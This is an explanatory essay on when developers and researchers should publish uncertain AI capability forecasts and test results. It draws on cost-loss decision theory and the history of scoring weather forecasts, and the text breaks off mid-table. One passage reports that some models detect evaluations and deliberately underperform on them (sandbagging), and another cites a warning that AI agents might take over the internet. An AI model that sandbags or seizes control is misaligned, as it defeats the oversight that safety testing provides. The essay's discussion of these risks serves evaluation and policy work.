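# When to publish early or uncertain AI capability forecasts and evaluation results

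## What counts as an early or uncertain release, and how can it go wrong?

People who build, test or study artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have evidence about what those systems can do, or will soon be able to do, before they are sure of it. A company may see an unfinished model break into a practice network, or a research group may extend a trend line to predict when models will gain a capability. They then have to choose between publishing the finding now, with its uncertainties, and waiting for better evidence. Waiting leaves other people less time to prepare, but publishing now may alarm them over nothing.

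### Forecasts, tests and two kinds of doubt

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a task or function that a system can perform, and how well it performs it under given conditions. Governments commissioned this review of the science after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A capability forecast is a dated or conditional prediction of what AI systems will be able to do. A capability evaluation is a test, run by the developer or an outside body, of what a system can already do.

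Forecasting and evaluation use largely different methods. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that scientists from 11 countries helped to draw up, counts trend analysis, risk modelling and the study of usage data as forecasting, and puts audits and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) under a separate heading. Anyone with access to a model can repeat an evaluation within a week, but nobody can check a forecast about 2028 until that year. When a developer tests an unfinished model, though, anyone who applies the result to the version that customers will get is making a forecast.

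Some forecasts are conditional. In September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. If a year passes without a takeover, he may have been wrong, companies may have heeded the warning, or a takeover may have been possible but not happened.

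"Early" and "uncertain" are different faults. A result is early when little time has passed, so testing is unfinished, the model is still changing, or nobody outside has checked it. It is uncertain when the margin of error is wide or specialists dispute the method. Earliness goes away with more work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a few days of test results when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a coming model called Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It reported 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that further tests had settled the matter.

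Some uncertainty remains no matter how much a system is tested. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers doubt whether its results are reproducible, since they vary with who is on the team, what instructions the team gets, how many rounds it plays and which tools the model may use. A two-year-old red-team finding can therefore be uncertain without being early. An early finding can also settle whether an ability exists. If a model writes a working attack on its first day of testing, later tests can only show how often it succeeds. The case for waiting to publish therefore depends on whether time will reduce the uncertainty.

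### Thresholds, and why developers write "we cannot rule out"

Many early releases concern a capability threshold, a level of ability defined in advance at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches Critical if, among other things, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI must protect the model even during development, and it has committed to halt further development until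 it has specified adequate safeguards.

A statement about what a model can do therefore also implies what the company must now spend and postpone, which helps explain the guarded wording.

A developer can claim that a model has a capability only after seeing the model demonstrate it. Demonstrating some weapons capabilities is itself dangerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that testers might have to prompt the model to take part in weapons work. A developer who claims that the model lacks a capability would have to rule out every wording of the request and every tool or helper that a user might add, and red teams often miss faults, especially when they are short of access or money. Most early results establish neither claim, so the developer's own policy determines who bears the burden of proof.

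In a precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as having passed a capability threshold because it cannot show otherwise. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes an example from 2025. The policy then in force required the company to apply its stricter standard if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Its new model, Claude Opus 4, had done much better than its predecessor on the key tests. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stricter standard, but wrote that it "could not rule out the need" and applied the standard as a precaution. It kept the option of removing the protections if further testing put the model below the threshold. Several developers made similar announcements that year.

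*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised Anthropic for a "safety buffer", meaning tests that a model triggers slightly below the level of real concern, so that no model passes that level unnoticed between rounds of testing. With a buffer, some alerts will concern models that are still below that level.

When a developer writes "we cannot rule out" that a model has an ability, it is describing its evidence. The statement is equally true of a model that has the ability and one that lacks it but was barely tested. It also gives no probability, so a developer who privately puts the chance at 2 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent can both sign it. A company with weak tests will have reason to write it more often than a company with good tests, even when their models are equally dangerous.

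### Four outcomes, and a fifth way to be wrong

Once the outcome is known, anyone can classify a yes-or-no warning by whether someone issued it and whether the event happened. The examples below are invented.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | Hit. A forecasting group publishes in March that an AI system will write working attacks on a common office router within the year. One does in October. | False alarm. A developer warns that its new model may guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Six months of laboratory trials with beginners show no such help. |
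| Nobody warned | Miss. An outside evaluator hears a model imitate a voice perfectly in three trials and holds the result back to run more. Fraudsters are using the ability before the paper is ready. | Correct negative. A developer sees signs that a model can copy itself to another computer and keeps quiet. The signs come from a fault in the test, and no such ability appears. |

Counts of these outcomes can be used to score a warning system, but only if somebody has fixed the event and the deadline beforehand. A warning phrased as "we cannot rule out" doesn't commit to any event happening, so people must agree on which later finding would count against it before anyone can call it a false alarm. The outcomes in the bottom row are also much harder to see than those in the top row. A false alarm is on record with a date and a name, while a miss may come to light only if an insider later admits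 that there had been signs, and nobody keeps a list of the times when silence was right.

False reassurance happens when a published finding that a model is harmless, or lacks an ability, proves wrong or goes out of date. It has no cell of its own in the table, where it would count as a miss, the same as silence. Unlike silence, though, it gives people a reason to relax when they might otherwise have stayed on guard.

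Honest testers can give false reassurance. Bengio and colleagues stress that a failure to find risks does not mean that risks are low. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The rule in OpenAI's framework for such cases is to find a way to draw out the model's full ability, or else to assume a cautious upper bound instead of the measured score.

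Reassuring results can also go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its tests had so far shown even its most advanced models to be too weak, without any safeguards, to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. By February 2026 it was treating a newly released model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had warned in the same April document that more dangerous systems were close, but a reader who remembered only the finding was out of date within ten months. Newspapers can add to the problem by presenting older findings as current. In September 2026 The Korea Times cited the *International AI Safety Report* on what "current systems" could do. The finding may still have held, but the report drew on evidence from before December 2025, at least nine months earlier.

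### Lead time

The value of a hit depends on its lead time, the time between the warning and the event. Suppose that from 1 June criminals will be able to use an AI system to break into a certain kind of hospital software, and that hospitals need ten weeks to replace it. A warning on 1 March leaves them thirteen weeks, which is enough, but a warning on 1 May leaves only four, which is too few even if the warning rests on better evidence.

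How early a warning needs to come depends on who has to act on it. Software maintainers can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but major legislation typically takes years, as Bengio and colleagues observe. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, so a warning that gives maintainers enough time may come far too late for legislators.

Unlike any other source of warnings, a developer can lengthen the lead time by holding back its own model, though it cannot hold back anyone else's. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the ability. An early result about one company's unreleased model is therefore also a rough forecast of what models outside any company's control will be able to do.

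### Who gains and who loses

The developer usually knows the most because it has the internal test results and the history of what went wrong in training, and its in-house systems may be stronger than any on the market. By publishing early, it can recruit outside help and show that it keeps its commitments. It also benefits, less respectably, because warning that a model may be dangerous tells people that the model is powerful. But it may have to delay a product and lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and it may give away technical secrets.

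Independent forecasters rarely have access to unreleased models. They rely on their track record for credibility, which a correct early forecast can build and a few false alarms can undo. Outside evaluators are in a more awkward position because they can influence safeguards only if they report before release, but they often depend on the developer for access to the model. A hasty finding that proves wrong damages their credibility with both the developer and the public.

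Early releases give governments time to prepare and information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. However, an official who acts on a weak result may entrench a rule that does no good. Early results also give the press news, which is sometimes exclusive, as when OpenAI told Axios first about Astra. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) left out the doubt expressed in the article's first sentence, so people who read only the headline got a firmer claim than OpenAI had made.

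The public has the most at stake and is the least able to check the evidence. Missed risks can harm people, and false alarms cause worry and wasted precautions. Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure in which many AI harms fall on third parties, so a company may have too little reason to spend money on preventing them. The same reasoning applies to warnings, because the party with the best early evidence does not suffer all the harm that results from withholding it.

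### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who must decide about AI while the evidence is still thin face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their measures may prove unnecessary, ineffective or even harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared for the danger. The dilemma arises because capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. The review takes neither side and makes no policy recommendations.

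It traces the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things that others do not. Publication can do a good deal about the unequal knowledge but little about the scientific gaps. If a developer cannot tell what its own test result means, readers of the published result have to interpret it with less information than the developer had. Publishing a weak finding does not make it stronger, but it may still be worthwhile because some readers may have better methods or may need to start preparing.

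If-then commitments are a partial solution. A developer or government decides now what it will do if a later test shows a specified ability. Capability thresholds are commitments of this sort. They let people debate the response before they are under pressure to act, but they depend on the test detecting the ability in time.

### What the holder of an uncertain result can do

The dilemma as Bengio and colleagues describe it belongs to those who make policy. A step before it, someone holds a result that policymakers have not seen. That person or organisation has five choices:

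- Publish in full: the finding, the method and the doubts, so that others can check the work. Nobody can take the information back afterwards.
- Publish with limits. The holder announces the finding and withholds what would help an attacker or a competitor. OpenAI, for instance, promises only summaries of its findings, "where feasible", on abilities that it studies but has not yet set thresholds for.
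- Tell a few in confidence, such as a government agency, another laboratory or the people who can repair the weakness. OpenAI took this course with two unknown software flaws that Astra had found during a test, and reported them to the software's maintainers.
- Wait, and use the time to finish testing or bring in an outside check.
- Never publish. The reason may be security or trade secrecy. It may also be embarrassment, and outsiders will seldom be able to tell which.

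A holder can combine these options, for example by telling the maintainers today and everyone else once the fix is ready. A holder who waits needs to set a date or name a result that would end the wait. Otherwise they can always find one more test to run, and may never publish even though they never decided against it.

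## How likely must a danger be before a warning is worth publishing?

An unlikely danger can still deserve a warning if preparing for it costs little compared with the harm that preparation would prevent. Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to calculate how likely a danger must be to justify a warning, and the same calculation applies to warnings about AI.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L from an event that has probability p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whether or not the event happens, while someone who doesn't take it loses L only if the event happens, which is p × L on average. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average whenever p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio.

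*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. It puts the cost of the villagers' response at $60 (six people losing an hour's work at $10 an hour) and the loss from a wolf attack at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should shout even when he thinks a wolf is only 10 per cent likely. If he always shouted at exactly that probability, the village would break even with nine false alarms in every ten shouts, but Aesop's villagers stopped responding after two or three.

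If the harm a warning could prevent is a hundred times the harm it would cause, the threshold for the danger's probability falls to 1 per cent, and up to 99 false alarms are worth bearing for each real danger. Some people who worry about AI have used this arithmetic to argue that nobody should be ashamed of a single warning that came to nothing. If people believe they have only one chance to raise an alarm, they will save it until the danger is obvious, which is usually too late.

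A lookout who warns of everything above 1 per cent should expect at most 99 false warnings in 100. The actual share will be lower, because some warnings will be for dangers with a 20 or 60 per cent chance, and fewer of those will be false. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, where forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, 45 per cent of warnings are false if the lookout warns of everything above 10 per cent, compared with a maximum of 90 per cent.

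A warning system must also be able to distinguish real dangers from false alarms. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) calculates how well it must do this to save more than doing nothing. Suppose acting on a warning costs one hundredth of the loss it would prevent, and the danger occurs on one occasion in 10,000. By his formula, the system must be about 101 times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not. Acting on random warnings would therefore cost more than it saved.

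L includes only the loss that the warning can still prevent. Richardson points out in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* that a forecast benefits people only if it leads them to do something they would not have done anyway. If hospitals are already replacing a vulnerable program, a warning about it does not help them. If the replacement would prevent only a fifth of the harm, the threshold is five times as high as it would be if it prevented all of it.

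### Shepherds and their neighbours

The shepherd and his neighbours may have different thresholds. Suppose that losing the flock would be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for the neighbours, who own just a few of the sheep. The shepherd sees something move in the trees and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is a wolf. He is right to shout, because his threshold is 1 per cent, but the neighbours are right to stay at home even if they fully believe him, because theirs is 10 per cent. If they learn that he usually shouts when the chance is this low, they will also stay at home when there is a wolf.

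Paying the neighbours might bring them out, whereas better proof of the boy's honesty would not. If the chance of a wolf is 5 per cent, running costs each neighbour 1 and on average saves each neighbour 0.5 and the shepherd 5. The shepherd could therefore pay the neighbours to come and still gain. A government would be doing the same if it paid small hospitals to replace risky software.

AI developers, by contrast, often have too little incentive to warn, since most of the harm from their silence falls on others. If a developer bears the whole cost of a warning, 1, but only a tenth of the loss it would prevent, 100, then warning is worthwhile for the developer only when the danger is at least 10 per cent likely. For the public, the threshold is 1 per cent. Between those two figures, the developer has a financial reason to keep quiet, in addition to any concern about possible blame for a false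 alarm.

### Publishing the probability

Anyone who issues a yes-or-no alarm has to pick a threshold, which means choosing a cost-loss ratio for everyone who hears it. Suppose a forecast puts the chance that an AI system will write working attacks on a common office router within the year at 15 per cent.

| Who hears it | What they could do | Cost-loss ratio | Best choice at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
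| The router's manufacturer | Write a repair | 0.02 | Act |
| A hospital | Bring forward a planned replacement | 0.10 | Act |
| A small shop | Close for a week to refit | 0.40 | Wait |

If the forecaster warns only when the probability is above 50 per cent, all three do nothing, and the manufacturer and the hospital are worse off. If the forecaster warns whenever it is above 5 per cent, the shop closes for no good reason. Publishing the 15 per cent figure itself lets all three choose correctly.

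Richardson measured this effect in real forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which gave the probability of unusually warm air over Europe six days ahead. A user with a ratio of 0.1 who acted whenever the probability reached 10 per cent got 40 per cent of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have brought. If the same user acted only when the probability exceeded 50 per cent, the forecasts brought no benefit. Richardson found no single threshold that made the forecasts valuable to every user.

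People may not handle probabilities as well as the theory requires. Bolton and Katok (2018) tested this in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, using a laboratory game with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, players either paid a fixed cost (25 tokens for half of them, 75 for the rest) or risked losing 100 tokens. The loss came up half the time over the whole game, so a player with no other information did best to pay when the cost was 25 and take the risk when it was 75. Some players saw the probability of a loss in each round, some saw only advice on what to do, and some saw both.

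When the right move was to depart from that default, low-cost players chose correctly 94 per cent of the time if they saw the probability and 68 per cent if they saw only advice. High-cost players chose correctly 88 and 62 per cent of the time. When the default was right, players who saw only advice did somewhat better than those who saw the probability, by 87 to 78 per cent among low-cost players and 86 to 81 per cent among high-cost players. Players who saw both came close to the better figure each time.

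Bolton and Katok calculated the advice in the game from each player's actual cost, which gave advice without a probability an advantage. A public alarm about AI reaches people with very different costs. Since most such alarms ask people to change what they are already doing, the experiment supports publishing the probability, with advice beside it for those who want it.

Wilks, of Cornell University, considers probabilities essential for keeping the forecaster's job separate from the decision maker's. Weather forecasting separates the two almost completely, because the service publishes a probability every day, even when it is 2 per cent. An AI developer that publishes only when it is worried does not separate them. People will take the announcement itself as an alarm, whatever probability it gives, and the developer still has to choose a threshold for making it. The developer could avoid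 most of that choice by publishing a probability for every new model on a fixed schedule.

### When a false alarm costs trust

So far, the only loss counted from a false alarm has been the wasted precaution. Suppose a false alarm also damages the warner's future credibility, a loss of T, but everyone still responds to the present warning. Publishing then means losing C, plus T if nothing happens, for an average loss of C + (1 − p) × T. The average loss from silence is still p × L. The two are equal when p is (C + T)/(L + T).

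With C at 1, L at 100 and T at 5, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 5.7 per cent. The shepherd can now justify between 16 and 17 false alarms for each wolf, down from 99. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured T for AI warnings. Even in other fields, the evidence is mixed on whether false alarms reduce trust much.

Staying silent can also damage credibility, so people who consider only the embarrassment of a false alarm will set the threshold for warning too high. If a developer kept quiet about signs of a danger that then arrived, it might lose more trust than it would have lost from a false alarm. Adding 20 for this lost credibility to the loss from a miss brings the threshold in the example back down to 4.8 per cent.

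Roulston and Smith instead model lost trust as a lower response rate. The lower the threshold for warnings, the smaller the share of people who respond to any of them, including the true ones. The model has no separate penalty for a false alarm. If the share who respond equals the threshold, so that half of people respond to a forecaster who warns above 50 per cent, and precautions cost very little, the best threshold is 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather.

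With more tolerant users the best threshold is lower, but it can still be far above the cost-loss ratio. In one of their cases, where the ratio is 0.01, their formula implies that about 40 per cent of users would respond if the forecaster warned of everything above 1 per cent, and 79 per cent would if the forecaster warned only above 30 per cent. The 30 per cent threshold is the best choice, and it cuts the average cost by more than half. The simpler formula would give the same threshold only if T were about 41 times the cost of the precaution.

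Applying the 30 or 58 per cent figure to AI would be a mistake. Both come from cases where forecasts are spread almost evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Confident forecasts are common in those cases, and a forecaster who warns only above 30 per cent still covers about nine events in ten. For rare events, Roulston and Smith assume that confident forecasts are rare too. If users are also very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5 per cent. AI catastrophes seem closer to the rare-event case, and a forecaster who waited for 60 per cent confidence might never warn of one.

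Roulston and Smith ultimately advise forecasters to publish only probabilities unless they are ready to state and defend the assumptions behind an alarm. They do not want forecasters to set warning thresholds according to the public's tolerance for false alarms, and they admit that the link between false alarms and public response is poorly understood.

A stated probability also gives people a fair way to decide how much less to trust a forecaster when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay that discusses AI among other cases, compares someone who gives a disaster a 2 per cent chance on each occasion with someone who gives it no chance. If a listener initially thinks the two are equally likely to be right, and three occasions pass without a disaster, the listener's confidence in the first person should fall only from 50 to 48.5 per cent.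 By the same arithmetic, if the first person had said 90 per cent each time, that confidence would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

Even a cautious forecaster loses credibility eventually, because after 50 occasions on which nothing happened, confidence in the 2 per cent view would fall to about 27 per cent. The essay also distinguishes dangers that grow from dangers that stay level. If a patient keeps raising the dose of an untested drug, a doctor who urged caution at 100, 250 and 500 milligrams has not been discredited when the patient reaches 1,000 unharmed, because some dose must be toxic. The essay counts AI as a growing danger because it would be surprising if the technology never became dangerous, however far it advanced. Someone who warns at every election that the winner will abolish democracy cannot use the doctor's defence, because nothing makes that outcome more likely each time.

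### Waiting for a better test

Someone who is unsure of a result can often run another test before saying anything. Whether that is wise depends on how much the test would reveal and how long it would take. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous ability, and that precautions would cost 1 and prevent a loss of 10 if it does. Publishing now is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.

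A better test will be ready later. It detects 90 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. In 100 situations like this one, it would flag 26 models, 18 of them dangerous and 8 harmless. If the developer waits and warns only after a flag, people take precautions 26 per cent of the time and avert the loss 18 per cent of the time. The value of waiting is therefore 0.18 times the loss people can still avert by then, minus 0.26 for the precautions.

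| Loss still avertable after the delay | Value of waiting | Value of publishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the delay does no harm) | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

If the test were instant, it would be worth 0.54, mostly because it would spare people from preparing for models that turn out to be harmless. The delay cancels that gain once it reduces what an early warning could have saved from 10 units to 7.

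In practice, the loss a warning can prevent may not shrink steadily as publication is delayed. If hospitals need ten weeks to replace a vulnerable program and attacks will begin in thirteen, the developer can spend three weeks on further tests without putting them at risk. After a four-week delay, the hospitals would still be exposed when the attacks begin. A developer that doesn't know how long others need to prepare can't tell whether it has time to wait.

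A test is also worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. If the developer had started at 60 per cent instead of 20, a clean result would still have left the chance at about 14 per cent, above the threshold of 10. It would have had to warn either way, so testing first could only have delayed the warning. At 5 per cent, the sign is too weak to publish, but a flag from the test would raise the chance to 32 per cent, so the developer should test before publishing.

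In *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021) extend the cost-loss model to the choice between acting now and waiting. The answer depends on how likely the forecast probability is to change in the next forecast, and by how much. They tested their rule on real temperature forecasts, and in most settings it led to better decisions than three simpler rules. They suggest that forecasters could publish extra information to support such decisions. For an AI developer, this might be the date of the next test and the results that would change the developer's assessment.

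People who receive a warning can use that information to decide for themselves whether to wait for firmer results. After OpenAI's early warning about Astra, a software maintainer who could prepare with little effort had no reason to wait, but a company facing an expensive shutdown might reasonably have waited.

### When the numbers are in doubt

Some losses have no agreed value. If L includes many deaths, or the end of civilisation, people can make it as large as they like, and the threshold then falls so close to zero that the rule justifies a warning about almost anything. Two such dangers can't both get top priority for the same money and attention, so anyone who issues a warning still has to show that this danger is more probable, or easier to prevent, than the others.

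Minimising the average loss may also be the wrong aim when a single loss could be ruinous. Stephenson gives the example of a hazard that occurs once a month on average and causes a loss ten times the cost of protection. A false alarm rate of 8 per cent keeps average losses lowest, but limiting the losses of the worst months requires a rate of 23 per cent. By his formulas, the higher rate means about seven warnings a month instead of three, and a detection rate of about 75 per cent instead of 47. The gap widens as the hazard becomes rarer. The ordinary cost-loss rule therefore leads to too few warnings for someone who mainly fears the worst case.

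There is usually no agreed probability either. Weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts against what happened, but there is no comparable record for the first AI system able to do some dangerous thing. Disagreement matters less, however, when every estimate falls on the same side of the receiver's ratio. If specialists put the probability of a danger anywhere between 15 and 60 per cent, a hospital with a ratio of 0.1 should act without waiting for them to agree. If their estimates range from 1 to 40 per cent, the hospital needs to know who holds which view and why, and an average would hide that. A publisher should therefore give the range as well as a central figure.

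Precautions can also do harm. *When should the fire alarm go off*, a forum post on where to set such thresholds, gives the example of a sprinkler system, which can save a building but can also cause damage if dust in the air keeps setting it off. In the cost-loss rule, C includes such damage. Suppose a hospital responds to a warning by switching off an AI system that helps sort emergency patients. Switching it off costs 1 in staff time and would avert a loss of 100, but it also carries a 3 per cent chance of a treatment delay that costs 50. The expected cost is therefore 2.5, and the threshold rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent. Keeping the system on and having a nurse check its decisions might avert less of the loss, but the hospital could justify this at a lower probability if it cost little and delayed nobody's treatment.

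## How are warnings scored once the outcome is known?

The cost-loss rule is only as good as the probabilities people put into it, and the only way to check those is to compare past warnings with what happened. Meteorologists have argued about how to do this since 1884, when an American forecaster published tornado forecasts that looked almost perfect.

### Finley's tornadoes

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the tornado forecasts of John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps. From March to May 1884, Finley forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Tornadoes occurred after 28 of his 100 forecasts of a tornado and 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, so 96.6 per cent of his forecasts were correct.

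Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right more often than Finley. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so that forecaster would have made 51 mistakes, against Finley's 95, and been right 98.2 per cent of the time.

| Score | Formula | Finley | Never warning | Always warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
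| Accuracy | (hits + correct negatives) / all forecasts | 2,708 / 2,803 = 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Detection rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 28 / 51 = 54.9% | 0% | 100% |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms / (hits + false alarms) | 72 / 100 = 72% | undefined | 98.2% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives) | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Critical success index | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 28 / 123 = 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 |
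| Peirce skill score | detection rate − false alarm rate | 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523 | 0 | 0 |

Never issuing a warning scores higher on accuracy because correct negatives, which are easy to get when tornadoes are rare, make up nearly the whole score. The critical success index leaves them out. Gilbert, who devised the index under another name, noticed that it tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones, whatever the forecaster's skill. He also calculated that 100 warnings issued at random would have hit about 1.8 tornadoes by chance. When he subtracted those from the index's numerator and denominator, Finley's score fell only slightly, to 0.216.

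The logician C. S. Peirce imagined a forecaster who consults an infallible source for some share of his forecasts and guesses at random for the rest. That share equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Finley's record is what such a forecaster would produce by consulting the source 52 per cent of the time.

The Peirce score also has a weakness. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, explains that the score comes close to the detection rate when events are rare, because the false alarm rate is then tiny. If Finley had issued 200 more warnings and correctly predicted ten more tornadoes with them, his Peirce score would have risen from 0.523 to 0.650, while his critical success index would have fallen from 0.228 to 0.121.

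Those 200 warnings would have been worthwhile if the cost-loss ratio, meaning the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it averts, was below one in twenty. Each score implies a different ratio. One more warning would have improved Finley's accuracy only if it was more than 50 per cent likely to come true. The threshold was about 18 per cent for his critical success index and 1.8 per cent, the base rate of tornadoes, for his Peirce score. Anyone who ranks forecasters by one of these scores is therefore choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how many false alarms to accept for each hit.

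Murphy quotes one of Finley's contemporaries, Nichols, who wrote that a probability too low for an ordinary forecast might still justify a tornado warning. Another contemporary, Köppen, thought that no single number could express a forecast's value.

### Ratio, rate and close calls

Finley's false alarm ratio is 72 per cent and his false alarm rate is 2.6 per cent, so confusing the two can make the same forecaster look very bad or very good. Specialists have confused them. Barnes and colleagues called the ratio a "rate" in a 2007 article on weather warnings and corrected the error in *Corrigendum* (2009). They also surveyed 26 articles in American meteorological journals that used the terms, and found that ten used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They suggested calling the ratio the "probability of false alarm" and the rate the "probability of false detection", and asked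 authors to state how they calculated their figures.

The false alarm ratio also depends heavily on how common the event is. If tornadoes had been ten times rarer and Finley had kept the same detection rate and false alarm rate, about 96 per cent of his warnings would have been false. Even skilled forecasters will have a high false alarm ratio when they warn of very rare dangers.

The 2007 article mainly addressed a different fault in these scores. The standard table counts a tornado warning as a false alarm whether it misses by two minutes or two hours, and the article argued that these misses should be scored differently. It proposed sorting events into five classes (unwarned, under-warned, perfectly warned, over-warned and falsely warned) according to how far the warning was off in intensity, place and time.

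Near misses seem to be common. In *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes*, Hannah Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson examined 13,593 false alarms that the US National Weather Service issued between 2000 and 2004. In 9,293 cases, or 68 per cent, the office that issued the warning confirmed at least one tornado in its area the same day. The Tallahassee office issued 70 false alarms on the day Hurricane Ivan approached in 2004, but it also recorded 18 tornadoes. The Nashville office issued 40 on a February evening in 2000 when central and eastern Tennessee had no tornadoes, damaging wind or large hail. A false alarm ratio counts all 110 of these warnings the same way.

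The 68 per cent is a generous count of close calls, because an office covers a large area and a day is a long window. But some of the warnings scored as false alarms were probably hits, because weak tornadoes in sparsely populated areas sometimes go unconfirmed.

For AI, a close call might be a forecast in March that a system will write working attacks on a common office router by the end of the year, when the first such attack comes the next January. A manufacturer who prepared in time would be grateful for the warning, even though it counts as a false alarm. But almost any failed forecast can look like a close call to the person who made it, so the rules for partial credit need to be set in advance. For instance, a forecast could get half marks if the event is up to three months late and none after that.

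### Scoring probabilities

The table for Finley's forecasters works only for yes-or-no forecasts. For probability forecasts, the usual penalties are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the Brier score is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln p when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. Lower scores are better for both, and people average them over many forecasts.

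Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. Two of the ten events happen, both among the first five questions.

| Stated probabilities | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for all ten | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 40% for the first five, 0% for the rest | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 90% for the first five, 10% for the rest | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The first two forecasters are calibrated. Events that the first called 20 per cent likely happened 20 per cent of the time, and events that the second called 40 per cent likely happened 40 per cent of the time. The second scores better because she also identified the five questions on which the event was more likely. The third picked out the same five but was far too sure that those events would happen, and his Brier score is no better than if he had answered 50 per cent every time.

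Both scores are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 20 per cent likely expects a Brier score of 0.16 if she says so. She expects a worse score of 0.25 if she says 50 per cent to sound alarmed, or 0.20 if she says zero to sound calm.

The two rules differ most over rare events. Suppose one forecaster had given an AI catastrophe a 1 per cent chance, another had given it 0.01 per cent, and it happened. Their Brier scores would be nearly the same, at 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 9.2. Someone who had called it impossible would get an infinite logarithmic score, which no later forecasts could offset. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for improbable but serious dangers, as long as forecasters don't round small probabilities down to zero.

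A verification guide from CAWCR says that when missing an event has very serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, deliberately forecasting it too often may be justified. It adds that squared-error scores would penalize this heavily. A forecaster who publishes a probability doesn't need to inflate it.

Finley's forecasts also look better as probabilities. He described conditions only as "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, and chose to count these as predictions that tornadoes would or would not come. Treated as certainties, his forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, worse than the 0.018 of a forecaster who never warned. But tornadoes followed 28 per cent of his favourable forecasts and 0.9 per cent of his unfavourable ones. If he had published those two probabilities, his score would have been 0.015, better than never warning. That score is slightly generous because he couldn't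 have known the exact percentages beforehand, but he did know something about tornadoes that yes-or-no scoring doesn't measure.

### The forecaster's dilemma

All these scores assume that someone collects every forecast, including the routine ones. In practice, people usually look back to see who predicted an event only when the event was terrible. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows what goes wrong when a forecaster's reputation depends only on those events.

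A simulation generated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a signal that a good forecaster can see and a larger amount of noise that nobody can predict. One forecaster reported the signal exactly, which was the best anyone could do. Another ignored it and always forecast the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to the signal, a gross exaggeration given that only one observation in 20 exceeded 1.64.

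| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, cases above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the signal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
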